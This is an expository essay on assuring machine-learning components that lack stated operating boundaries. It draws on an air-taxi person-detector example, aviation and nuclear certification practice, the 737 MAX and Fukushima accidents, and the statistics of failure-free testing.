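# Can engineers assure machine-learning components that have no explicit operating boundaries?

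## Assurance, operating boundaries and machine-learning components

In engineering, assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence that others can check, that a system has a stated property such as safety. Engineers normally assure a part only within limits, such as a valve up to a certain temperature or an autopilot within a certain range of speeds and altitudes. But engineers fit the behaviour of a machine-learning component to data instead of writing it out as rules, and developers report its performance as a statistic, often without stating the conditions under which the statistic holds. Specialists disagree on whether anyone can assure a component when those conditions are unstated.

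A detector built at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) illustrates the problem. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes an air taxi approaching a vertiport, a landing site for such aircraft, with a camera pointing at the ground. A neural network draws a box around every person it detects in each image. If the landing could harm anyone on the site, the aircraft must break off and, for example, use another vertiport. The team trained the network, a reduced version of a standard object detector, on aerial photographs from the HERIDAL database and images from earlier test flights, without writing a rule for what a person looks like from above.

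### The vocabulary of assurance

*Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2025), the international vocabulary for the field, defines assurance as grounds for justified confidence in a claim. A claim is a true-or-false statement that some property stays within given limits, with a given degree of uncertainty, for a given period and "under stated conditions". "The detector finds people" is not a claim in this sense because it gives no limits or conditions. A much closer version would be "The detector finds at least 99 in 100 people standing on the pad, in daylight, from 20 to 50 metres up".

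A safety case sets out a claim, an argument and evidence so that an outsider can examine them. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) uses a common definition that requires the case to show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". Its top claim for a machine-learning component is also restricted to the defined environment, in which the component satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it.

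A hazard is a condition of a system in its environment that can lead to harm, such as an aircraft descending onto an occupied pad. Risk combines how often the harm would occur with how severe it would be. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats a system as safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates for that use. Under these definitions, a missed detection creates a hazard only when someone is on the pad and nothing else stops the descent. For this reason, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, insist that safety is a property of a whole system in its environment. They note that the US aviation regulator certifies airplanes, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a specific function in a specific airplane.

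In 1997 the software researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson distinguished requirements from specifications, and the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* summarises their definitions. A requirement describes the world as the customer wants the machine to make it, for example that no air taxi lands on a pad with a person on it. A specification describes something engineers can implement directly, such as a detector that outputs a box within a set number of milliseconds whenever a person fills at least a set number of pixels, and a rule that aborts the landing if there is any box. Domain assumptions connect the two. They describe how the world is regardless of the machine, for example that nobody on the pad is hidden under an awning. If such an assumption is false, the detector can meet its specification and the aircraft can still land on someone.

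An operating boundary marks the limits of the conditions under which engineers intend a claim about a component to hold. The car industry specifies these boundaries as an operational design domain (ODD). SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard vocabulary for driving automation, defines an ODD as the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system ... is specifically designed to function", including restrictions of environment, geography and time of day. In one of its examples, a driverless vehicle is designed to operate only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour.

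The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has adopted the idea for aircraft and split it into two layers. Its operational domain covers the whole AI-based system, while its ODD covers the learned component, including the distribution of the operating parameters and the dependencies between them. In the DLR example described by Torens and colleagues, the aircraft may fly at up to 100 metres and 15 metres per second, with the camera tilted by up to 45 degrees, in daylight and good weather. The detector has narrower limits of 20 to 50 metres, 10 metres per second and 10 degrees of tilt. The team chose those values based on the available training data and engineering judgment. From higher up, a person takes up too few pixels, and speed can blur the image.

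Writing down a boundary creates further assurance work. Under guidance from the University of York, engineers should assure that a vehicle operates safely inside the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. In the landing site example, every completed landing takes the aircraft through the last 20 metres, which are outside the detector's boundary, so some other provision has to cover that stretch.

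### Eight steps from environment to assurance case

Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, list eight simplified steps that engineers use to build critical systems such as flight controls. Applied to the landing site, the steps would produce roughly the following.

1. *Environment.* Engineers describe everything the system interacts with, including weather, other systems, people, and sensors with their ways of failing. Here that means the pad and its surface, the light, the camera, and the passengers and ground staff who might walk into view.

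2. *System requirements.* They state what effects the system is to have on that environment and leave open how it will achieve them. The aircraft shall land at a free vertiport and shall not land at an occupied one.

3. *Hazard analysis.* They search the environment and the requirements together for circumstances that could lead to harm. The list would include a person the camera does not pick up, a person who steps onto the pad after the last check, and an aborted landing with too little battery left to go elsewhere. The nuclear industry also fixes a design basis, the set of worst-case events that a plant must withstand. A counterpart here might be a child in grey clothes lying on grey concrete.

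4. *Safety requirements.* These constrain the system requirements, set acceptable failure rates and call for defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection. For the pad, engineers would fix how rarely an aircraft may descend onto a person, and they would rule that one missed detection must never be enough to cause it. A fence or a second sensor may follow from that rule.

5. *Requirements validation.* Engineers check that the safety requirements remove or reduce every hazard on the list, and they repeat the earlier steps until the result settles, because remedies bring hazards of their own. The abort rule protects people on the ground, but a run of false alarms could send an aircraft from pad to pad until its battery gives out.

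6. *System specification.* This sets down how the system is to work: image size, frame rate, the smallest figure the detector must find, the number of clear frames needed before descent.

7. *Implementation and verification.* The team builds the system and establishes that specification and implementation satisfy the safety requirements, either by analysis beforehand or by checks that run during flight.

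8. *Assurance case.* The last step gathers the results of the others into one argument, which outsiders can challenge and on which an authority can decide whether the air taxi may enter service.

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, although the industry relies mainly on code review, static analysis (inspecting a program without running it) and testing. They trace the failures to requirements validation and the steps that feed it. In the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight-control software, nobody had dealt properly with the likelihood and hazards of a single faulty sensor. A learned component thus weakens verification, which had been dependable, without reducing the problems in requirements validation and the steps before it.

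### What changes when behaviour comes from data

Verification of ordinary software depends on knowing how the program works. Programmers chose each instruction, and a reviewer can ask what it is for. The developers of a detector choose an architecture, training images and a measure of error, and an algorithm then adjusts millions of numbers to reduce the error. The National Academies report notes that even a network that makes no errors on its training images is not guaranteed to be right on new ones. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, writes that a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. For this reason, Bloomfield and Rushby identify specification and verification as the problem with learned components in general.

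Engineers often call such components "probabilistic", and the word runs together several facts that have different consequences for assurance.

One uncertainty is about what the training produced. The detector generalises from a sample of photographs, and a different sample would have yielded a different network.

The detector's score is a frequency. Torens and colleagues drew 587 images at random from the 6,993 that their drone had recorded, labelled them by hand and counted the true detections (TP), false alarms (FP) and misses (FN). They then computed two ratios. Precision, TP / (TP + FP), is the share of the detector's boxes that really contain a person. Recall, TP / (TP + FN), is the share of people in the images for whom the detector produced a correct box. Recall matters most when checking that a landing pad is empty, because a miss can lead to an injury, while a false alarm usually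 causes a detour.

*The missing link* (2021), on safety cases for perception in automated driving, uses notation that shows how a component's error rate depends on its operating conditions. The task is a function T: X → Y, from images to the correct sets of boxes, and the component is another function C: X → Y, intended to approximate T. A distribution P gives the probability that a particular frame occurs while the vehicle operates in its operational design domain (ODD). The error rate is the probability, under P, of meeting an image x for which C(x) differs from T(x). Suppose a detector misses everyone dressed in grey and nobody else. Its recall is 99 per cent where one person in a hundred wears grey, but the same network has a recall of about 50 per cent where half the ground staff wear grey overalls.

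The remaining sense concerns randomness in a model's output. A language model, for example, commonly picks each next word at random from a probability distribution, so it can give two different replies to the same question. The DLR detector doesn't choose its output at random, so it gives the same boxes for the same image every time, apart from small numerical differences between processors.

A fixed network can therefore be deterministic even though engineers know its behaviour only statistically. Khlaaf describes machine-learning models as non-deterministic, which fits a language model that samples its output better than a frozen detector. The detector's misses are closer to systematic failures, which come from a flaw in design or specification and recur whenever the triggering conditions recur, unlike hardware wear-out, which happens at seemingly random times. A detector that misses a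 man in grey on grey concrete will miss him again in the next identical frame. Torens and colleagues observe that their system processes up to 15 frames per second, so a hovering aircraft could assess the scene many times before descending. This repetition helps against errors that vary from frame to frame, but probably helps much less against errors that the scene itself causes.

### Three ways of lacking a boundary

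In the simplest case, a component has no explicit operating boundary because nobody wrote one. Machine-learning researchers tend to look for methods that work across many environments, and the National Academies report finds that they define those environments only implicitly, as whatever the training or test data span. Many projects also use data collected for another purpose. Inferring a boundary from image data is hard because images have so many dimensions that every new picture is far from every old one when compared pixel by pixel. If DLR had released its network with only a recall figure, a buyer would have had to guess from the photographs whether snow, night or a crowded rooftop was covered.

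In other cases a boundary exists, but its terms do not correspond to the component's inputs. A pilot can understand "good weather" as a limit, but a network receives pixel values. Low sun with long shadows, or glare on a wet pad after rain, may count as good weather and still produce images unlike any in training. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a study of vision-based landing, makes the general point that the system-level limits of an operational design domain (ODD) do not always match the data limits that matter to the learned component.

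The same gap affects the definition of the object to be detected. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) traces dictionary definitions from "pedestrian" to "a person going on foot" and from "person" to "human", without reaching a term that one could check against an image. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) finds the same problem in formal logic, where a formula could define a pedestrian by legs, torso, arms and head, but each of those is as hard to specify as a pedestrian. It suggests looking beyond conventional specification languages, for example to a wire-frame model of the body that people can understand and software can compare with pixels. The white paper adds that in some cases the data may be the only way to specify the intended function. The dataset must then meet the standards of a specification, including completeness and correctness.

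Finally, the intended use may be open. A general-purpose model is offered for many uses, most of which its developer has not specified. Suppose an operator replaced the DLR detector with such a model and asked it, image by image, whether anyone was on the pad. The model's developer could not have described the landing site, because the developer had not planned for one. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that for models of this type the first five steps, from environment to requirements validation, are difficult for the developer and fall to whoever builds the application. More careful drafting by the developer might close this gap for the DLR network, but it would not for a general-purpose model, because someone has to choose a use first.

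### Two positions

Some people hold that a safety claim without a boundary falls outside engineering. They reason that a claim can be true or false only under stated conditions, that hazards exist only in some environment, and that a safety case covers a given application in a given place. Aviation authorities approve a particular design against particular airworthiness requirements and have no procedure for a generic vehicle. Khlaaf uses this comparison to argue that general-purpose models with no defined operating envelope cannot be tractably evaluated for safety. Those who hold this view want developers to state the boundary before testing.

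The opposing view starts from the premise that the world is too complex to specify fully. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) concedes that nobody can enumerate every conceivable driving situation, and engineers mostly use machine learning where they cannot write a full specification. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) describes not needing one as an advantage of these algorithms. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) report that descriptions of complex operating environments often stay incomplete, because the dependencies between conditions such as weather and landing speed are almost impossible to define beforehand. They still want a boundary, and propose deriving it from data collected in operation.

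## What engineering has required of safety-critical systems

One argument against safety claims without defined boundaries is that engineers have always demanded such limits. This is mostly true in aviation, nuclear power, structural engineering and medicine, where regulators and engineers assess a product for a stated use. There is much less evidence that anyone in these fields listed in advance every situation the product would meet.

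### Aircraft and the flight envelope

A type certificate is a regulator's approval of an aircraft design. To get one in the United States, a manufacturer must show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), through analysis, testing or both, that the design complies with every applicable rule. The manufacturer also sets a flight envelope and publishes it in the flight manual. The envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes, weights and manoeuvres within which pilots may fly the airplane.

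The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular on equipment in large airplanes, says manufacturers should show that equipment works throughout the normal envelope, including any changes to it under emergency procedures. They should also consider outside conditions that the airplane is likely to encounter, such as turbulence, lightning, rain and strong radio fields, but only up to the severity established by certification standards and precedent. The boundary therefore depends on convention as well as physics, and an airplane may encounter conditions beyond it.

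Inside the boundary, the FAA does not expect manufacturers to predict every cause of failure. In fail-safe design, engineers assume that any single component may fail on any flight, however unlikely, and no such failure may be catastrophic. A catastrophic failure is one that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the airplane. Engineers have to show, for example, that the airplane can still land if a hydraulic pump stops, whether the cause is a worn bearing or something nobody had thought of.

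### The nuclear design basis

The worst-case events in a nuclear plant's design basis might include an earthquake of a certain strength, a flood of a certain height and a break in the largest coolant pipe. For each event, engineers show that the plant can still stop the chain reaction, remove heat from the fuel and confine radioactive material.

With this method, engineers don't have to analyse every event separately. A plant that can withstand a five-metre flood, for example, can also withstand smaller ones. The reasoning works only where engineers can rank events by severity and are confident that the worst one covers the rest.

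Protection systems also reduce the information needed during operation. Bloomfield and Rushby describe nuclear plants' "protection envelopes", which are limits on pressure, temperature, neutron flux and coolant flow. A protection system can shut the reactor down when the temperature passes a limit, whatever sequence of faults caused the rise, and it does not need detailed measurements from inside the core.

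Choosing the worst case is hard because records of earthquakes and floods are short. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reports in *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015) that common international practice in the 1960s and 1970s was to take the strongest earthquake on record in the region, increase its intensity or magnitude, and assume that it would strike at the closest possible distance to the site. The increase was meant to account for possible earthquakes that had not happened during the period of observation.

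US nuclear regulators are now giving estimated accident frequencies a larger role. In March 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission affirmed Part 53, a voluntary licensing route for commercial reactors. Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how often accident sequences would occur and how much harm they would do. Campbell (2026) explains in *Navigating Nuclear* that it largely complemented other evidence under the older routes. Under Part 53, it is central to safety classification and emergency planning. Applicants still have to say which hazards they have covered, including external events and the risks of novel fuels and coolants. In July 2026 the commission proposed a much broader rewrite of its licensing rules, which its chairman, Ho Nieh, said would remove "unnecessary conservatism", according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. In nuclear power, the field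 that made the design basis famous, people still disagree about how much margin is enough.

### How structural margins work

A margin is the difference between the load engineers expect and the load at which a part fails. US rules for large airplanes define the limit load as the greatest load expected in service, and the structure must carry it without harmful permanent deformation. Engineers multiply the limit load by 1.5 to get the ultimate load, which the structure must hold for at least three seconds without failing. If a wing's limit load comes from a manoeuvre at 2.5 times the force of gravity, the wing must withstand the load at 3.75 times the force of gravity.

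The extra strength covers weak batches of metal, errors in the load calculation and unusually violent gusts. The FAA lists margins among its fail-safe design techniques, as an allowance for "any undefined or unforeseeable adverse conditions". Aviation engineers have thus long accepted that they cannot foresee everything. A margin protects against an unforeseen event if the event adds load to the structure.

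Margins work because strength usually varies smoothly with load. A wing that survives 3.75 times gravity in a test will also survive 2.5 times, so one severe test supports a claim about a range of milder conditions. Even structures have exceptions. A wing can begin to flutter, or vibrate violently, at a particular combination of speed and stiffness. A static load test would not reveal this, so engineers analyse flutter separately.

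### Medicines: statistical evidence for a stated use

Medicine is the closest parallel to machine learning, because much of its evidence is statistical. Nobody can derive a new drug's effects on patients from its chemical structure alone. Researchers give the drug to a sample of people, compare them with others who did not receive it, and report the difference in how often outcomes occur. Doctors have used some drugs for decades without a full explanation of how they work.

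Regulators nevertheless approve such products within boundaries. A medicine's approved label states the condition the medicine treats (the indication), the dose, the patients who may take it, and the circumstances in which they should not (the contraindications). Those limits follow largely from the trials. A trial that enrolled only adults with healthy kidneys, for example, provides weak evidence about children or people with kidney failure.

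Whether a product is safe enough to approve can depend on the boundaries set for its use, as the history of thalidomide shows. A West German company began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and thousands of children whose mothers had taken it during pregnancy were born with severe limb defects. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration approved the same compound for a painful complication of leprosy, but required a restricted distribution programme to prevent its use during pregnancy.

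This precedent helps the developers of learned components by showing that a demanding regulator can accept a product on statistical evidence, without a complete account of its mechanism. But it also hurts their case, because it doesn't support accepting a success rate without a stated population.

The parallel is also imperfect. In many countries doctors may prescribe a medicine outside its approved indications, so the label limits the manufacturer's claims more firmly than it limits use. Medicine also tolerates far more risk than aviation, because a patient may reasonably accept a 1% chance of a side effect to treat a serious disease. A trial of 3,000 people will usually miss a harm that affects one person in 100,000, so regulators depend on reports made after approval to find it.

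### Why margins transfer poorly to software

A mechanical engineer can choose the reliability of a part, to some degree, by making it thicker or by tightening the manufacturing process. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* why software designers have very little ability to do the same. Software fails because of design faults, which are hard to avoid or tolerate. It often performs functions so new that past designs offer little guidance. And digital systems are discontinuous, so a tiny change in input can produce a completely different output.

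When a system's behavior is discontinuous, engineers have no basis for a safety margin. Littlewood and Strigini write that software failures are caused by specific, non-obvious combinations of events rather than by excessive levels of "some identifiable stress factor". A structural engineer can test a wing at 1.5 times the expected load because wings break under excessive load, but a program often has no comparable quantity to increase.

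Daniels and Tudor give two examples in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (2022). One program counts its own runs in a 16-bit counter, whose highest value is 65,535. It works correctly until the counter reaches that value. On the next run, the counter returns to zero and the output is wrong. Another program mishandles 29 February. If it is started on 1 March 2016, it will run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fail on 29 February 2020. That day is no more demanding than the day before, so testing the program under harsher conditions on ordinary dates would not have exposed the fault.

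Some software faults involve a measurable quantity, but margins may still give little warning. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up because its navigation software, reused from Ariane 4, could not store a horizontal velocity value too large for the space allotted to it. The software worked until the value passed the limit, then shut down without first becoming less accurate. Engineers could have protected the rocket with a margin on velocity, but only if they had known that velocity mattered to that line of code.

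Littlewood and Strigini argue that replacing software with hardware would not solve the problem, because the difficulty comes from complexity. A circuit that performs an equally complicated function may be just as hard to validate. They add that nobody knew how to characterise the "stress" an environment places on software, so engineers could not measure a program's reliability at one site and use the result to predict its reliability at another.

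A learned component behaves partly like a wing and partly like a conventional program. In the landing-site example, people look steadily smaller as the aircraft climbs, so height behaves a little like load, and a test of the detector at 60 metres provides some evidence about its performance at 50. But a man in grey overalls on grey concrete can be hard to detect even at ordinary values of height, speed and tilt, so a margin on any of those would not protect him.

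### The 10⁻⁹ target and the exemption for software

Engineers allowed software on aircraft without solving this problem. They had a numerical safety target for failures but decided not to apply it to software the way they applied it to hardware.

The target dates from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. As the FAA recounts, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour. They roughly estimated that 10 per cent of these accidents came from the design of aircraft systems, which gave a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all such causes together. Analysing every hazard in order to add up the probabilities was impractical, so they assumed that an airplane had no more than 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally:

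10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each condition.

The best-known number in aviation safety therefore rests on an assumed count. Regulators chose 100 because they could not practically complete the list.

Littlewood and Strigini consider a limit of one failure in a billion hours reasonable because large fleets fly so many hours and each airplane has many critical systems. They give the example of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. If each flies about 3,300 hours a year, the fleet accumulates roughly 10⁸ hours, and a failure condition with a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour has about a one-in-ten chance of occurring at least once.

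The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982. Its current guidance sets an acceptable rate for each failure condition based on its severity. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, uses the same severity scale to set software levels.

| Severity of the failure condition | Highest acceptable average rate per flight hour | Usual DO-178C software level |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | about 10⁻³ | D |
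| Major | about 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | about 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Catastrophic | about 10⁻⁹ | A |

The FAA applies the probabilities in the middle column only to "statistically controllable" contributors to a hazard, such as hardware parts with known failure rates, and not to the software itself. Even for these contributors, a calculated rate of 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur.

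For software, the FAA relies on development assurance, the planned and systematic work of finding and correcting errors in requirements, design and implementation. Engineers once tested simple systems exhaustively, but with complex systems they may be unable to determine all the possible states or run all the tests needed. Development assurance replaces exhaustive testing, and its rigour increases with the severity of a possible failure. Under DO-178C, developers trace requirements to code and to tests. At level C, the tests must execute every statement in the program. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the decision's outcome by itself.

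None of this work produces a failure rate. DO-178C states that developing software to a given level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software" (quoted by Daniels and Tudor). Reviews and tests can remove faults, but they don't show how many remain or how often operation will trigger them. A program with one serious fault might fail every day at one airport and never at another. The committee behind DO-178C also considered methods that predict reliability from measures such as program structure or the number of defects found, and concluded that their predictions did not deserve confidence.

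IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, sets target ranges for dangerous failures at four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that operates continuously, the range is 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour at SIL 1 and 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ at SIL 4. For a function that acts only when needed, such as an emergency shutdown, the standard instead sets a probability of failure per demand, from 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ at SIL 1 and from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ at SIL 4. IEC 61508 accepts statistical evidence about existing software in principle, but it requires extremely long periods of failure-free operation.

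Specialists still disagree about which approach is right. Daniels and Tudor argue that the statistical methods rest on unwarranted assumptions about software and lead to overconfidence. Littlewood and Strigini consider it unreasonable to exempt software from numerical requirements when engineers treat every other risk numerically. Both sides nevertheless doubt that anyone can demonstrate ultra-high reliability for complex software with the available statistical methods. Regulators also differ on how far careful development can substitute for measurement. According to Daniels and Tudor, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency will not accept careful development as the only protection against a shared error that could disable all of an aircraft's flight controls.

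Aviation regulators have approved critical software without a measured failure rate, but reviewers could compare the code with written requirements line by line, and the software served a defined function in a particular airplane. This precedent is probably of limited help to developers of learned components, because a neural network has no code that reviewers can compare with requirements in this way, and a component without a stated use also lacks a defined function.

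### The 737 MAX: a false assumption inside the envelope

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, which tended to push the nose up when the wing met the air at a steep angle. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to bring the nose down. MCAS relied on only one of the airplane's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time.

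According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, Boeing classified unintended MCAS operation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic. The company assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement, counter it at once with the controls and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabilizer. In the simulator, Boeing moved the stabilizer as MCAS would have but did not simulate the sensor fault that could trigger MCAS, so the test pilots did not face the shaking control column or the airspeed and altitude warnings that such a fault would also cause.

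The classification mattered because a "major" failure condition is allowed to occur about 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one, and the rule that no single failure may lead to disaster applies only to catastrophic conditions.

On 29 October 2018 the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. In about the last six minutes, the airplane automatically trimmed its nose down more than 20 times, and the crew eventually failed to counter it fully. All 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019 the two sensors on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 differed by about 59 degrees, and 157 people died. On the Lion Air airplane's previous flight, a different crew had met the same fault, switched off the automatic trim and landed safely. Boeing's assumption about pilots was therefore sometimes true, but that was not good enough because every life on board depended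 on it.

The sensor fault set off the accidents, but MCAS responded to the false reading as its designers intended. Rushby had warned in *Critical System Properties* (1993) that computer systems built to flawed requirements can have serious consequences even when they operate correctly. The flight envelope did not help because it limited speed, altitude and load, while the false assumption was about how pilots would behave during several simultaneous alarms.

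Boeing also did not consistently update its safety analyses as the design of MCAS changed. The company first intended the system for high-speed turns and later extended it to low speeds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, describes a change from a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive one. The panel also found that Boeing had reused data and assumptions from an earlier airplane without adding margins for unforeseen conditions.

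Bloomfield and Rushby attribute the crashes to problems with requirements rather than verification, but verification may also have failed. According to a heading in the US House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, MCAS "did not meet its own design requirements", and verification is meant to check a design against its requirements.

After the crashes, the *Preliminary Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* listed the use of a single sensor as the first safety issue and repeated MCAS commands as the second. Lawmakers responded to the crashes with a 2020 law that led the FAA to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and of the time pilots need to respond to them. The 2024 circular implements that instruction.

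### Fukushima: a wave beyond the design basis

Engineers at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan had written down a boundary for floods, and the sea exceeded it. The original design allowed for floods up to 3.1 metres above sea level. According to the IAEA, a tsunami from the 1960 earthquake in Chile had reached that height at Onahama, a port in the same prefecture. The designers had no historical record of tsunami levels at the plant or of earthquakes in the area offshore, and they took the absence of data as support for the low figure.

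The earthquake of 11 March 2011 had a magnitude of 9.0, whereas the Japanese assessments had assumed earthquakes of around magnitude 8 in the ocean trench offshore. The first wave had a runup height, measured at the furthest point it reached inland, of 4 to 5 metres, and seawalls built for a tsunami of 5.5 metres held it back. About ten minutes later, a wave with a runup height of 14 to 15 metres arrived. Runup height is not quite the same measure as the design flood level, but the two definitions differ far too little to explain the gap between 5.5 metres and 14 to 15 metres.

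The water flooded cooling pumps, emergency generators and electrical panels. Five of the six reactor units lost all alternating-current power, and the fuel melted in the three that had been running. The plant had several levels of protection, but one flood disabled equipment at every level at once.

The earthquake also exceeded the original design assumptions, yet the IAEA found no indication that the shaking had damaged the plant's main safety features. It credits Japan's conservative approach to earthquake design, which had left sufficient margins. The plant thus exceeded two of its boundaries within an hour but had an adequate margin for only one. Exceeding a limit slightly can also do more damage in a flood than under many structural loads. A wall half a metre too low may let in enough water to disable every generator in the basement, so the damage can increase suddenly, much as it does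 in software.

The operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company, had evidence that the boundary was too low. In 2009 it estimated a maximum tsunami height of 6.1 metres and raised some pump motors. It had also made a trial calculation, using an earthquake model that a Japanese government body proposed in 2002, which gave flood levels similar to those of 2011. The company was still evaluating the matter when the wave came and had taken no further protective measures. Japanese regulations did not then require operators to reassess such hazards periodically. Rules that took effect in 2013 require plants to re-evaluate earthquake and tsunami hazards and to prepare for damage to the reactor core if the original defences fail.

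### What the historical record supports

Regulators have sometimes given up on defining the relevant situations. The FAA exempts certain failures of emergency exits and emergency lighting from its probability requirements because so many different events can lead to an evacuation that it has been unable to define suitable scenarios for manufacturers to analyse. Instead, it requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability. The Joint Authorities Technical Review warns that, for complex aircraft systems in general, regulations are increasingly likely to miss some conceivable scenarios, and that complying with every regulation does not necessarily ensure safety.

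The history of these four fields therefore supports requiring developers to bound their claims, add margins where they know what to add them to, and revise a boundary when accidents or new evidence prove it wrong, but not to list every possible situation. A developer who cannot enumerate everything a camera might see is in the same position as Concorde's regulators, who assumed 100 catastrophic failure conditions because they could not work through them all. But those regulators knew which airplane they were assessing and what it was for. None of the four fields offers a comparable precedent for a developer who does not state what a component will be used for.

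## How much failure-free testing can prove

Development assurance doesn't give engineers a failure rate for their software. The direct way to get one is to run the component many times and count its failures. This is as easy with a neural network as with hand-written code, because counting failures doesn't require knowing how the component works, but the tests must resemble real use. If they do, and each situation turns up as often in testing as it will in operation, how many trials does the tester need?

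### The 3/n rule

A component that fails on each trial with probability p, independently of the other trials, succeeds n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.01, the chance of 300 successes in a row is just under 5 per cent, and it is smaller still for any larger p. A tester who sees 300 successes in a row can therefore rule out a failure probability of 0.01 or more at 95 per cent confidence.

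For other values of p, the tester sets (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solves for n:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is close to −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. After n trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure probability is therefore about 3/n at 95 per cent confidence and about 4.6/n at 99 per cent. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) shows this in tables for users of IEC 61508.

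| Claimed bound on failure probability | Failure-free trials, 95% confidence | Failure-free trials, 99% confidence | Time on one unit at 95%, if a trial is an hour of operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4,600 | 125 days |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 4.6 million | 342 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 342,000 years |

The bottom row is the aviation target for a catastrophic failure condition. A claim ten times stronger takes ten times as much testing. If one failure occurs, the tester needs about 4.7/p trials in total instead of 3/p.

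Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, explain the classical meaning of 95 per cent confidence: if the true failure rate were above the bound, a failure-free test would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of happening. Most people take it to mean a 19-in-20 chance that the claim is true, which is how Ladkin and Littlewood describe it. This is a different probability, and calculating it requires some view, formed before the test, of how reliable the component was likely to be.

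The same test results also support different bounds on the failure rate, depending on the confidence level. In *Limits to Dependability Assurance*, Littlewood (2007) gives the example of 4,602 demands without a failure, which support a bound of 10⁻³ at 99 per cent confidence, 0.5 × 10⁻³ at 90 per cent, and 0.15 × 10⁻³ at 50 per cent. A developer who quotes a failure rate without a confidence level has therefore made an incomplete claim.

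Testers also have to decide what counts as one trial. At 15 frames per second, the DLR detector could process 3,000 frames in 200 seconds while hovering over one man in an orange jacket. Those frames would be nearly identical and provide little more evidence than the first one. Ladkin and Littlewood treat everything a program receives between one reset and the next as a single input. By that definition, one approach to a vertiport is one trial, and supporting a claimed failure probability of 10⁻³ takes 3,000 approaches. Ladkin and Littlewood also require that the failure probability stay constant and that testers notice every failure.

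### Ultra-high reliability is out of reach

Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out how long such tests would take for flight controls. This kind of software repeats its calculation 10 to 100 times a second. If it performs K calculations an hour and each fails with probability p, the probability of at least one failure in t hours is

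P(t) = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Kpt)

In this exponential model, the failure rate, Kp, stays the same however long the software has been running, and the mean time to failure is 1/(Kp).

Butler and Finelli took a requirement of at most a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure during a ten-hour flight, which corresponds to a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. They imagined engineers putting n copies on test, replacing any copy that failed, and stopping at the r-th failure. The expected length of the test is the mean time to failure multiplied by r/n. With r = 1, they obtained these figures:

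| Copies on test | Expected duration |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Stopping at one failure gives the shortest test, but also a large chance of rejecting a good system or accepting a bad one. However, the requirement is ten times stricter than the FAA's 10⁻⁹ per hour, and relaxing it to that figure cuts every test duration by a factor of ten, to about 11 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli thought the cost of such systems would rarely allow testing more than ten copies.

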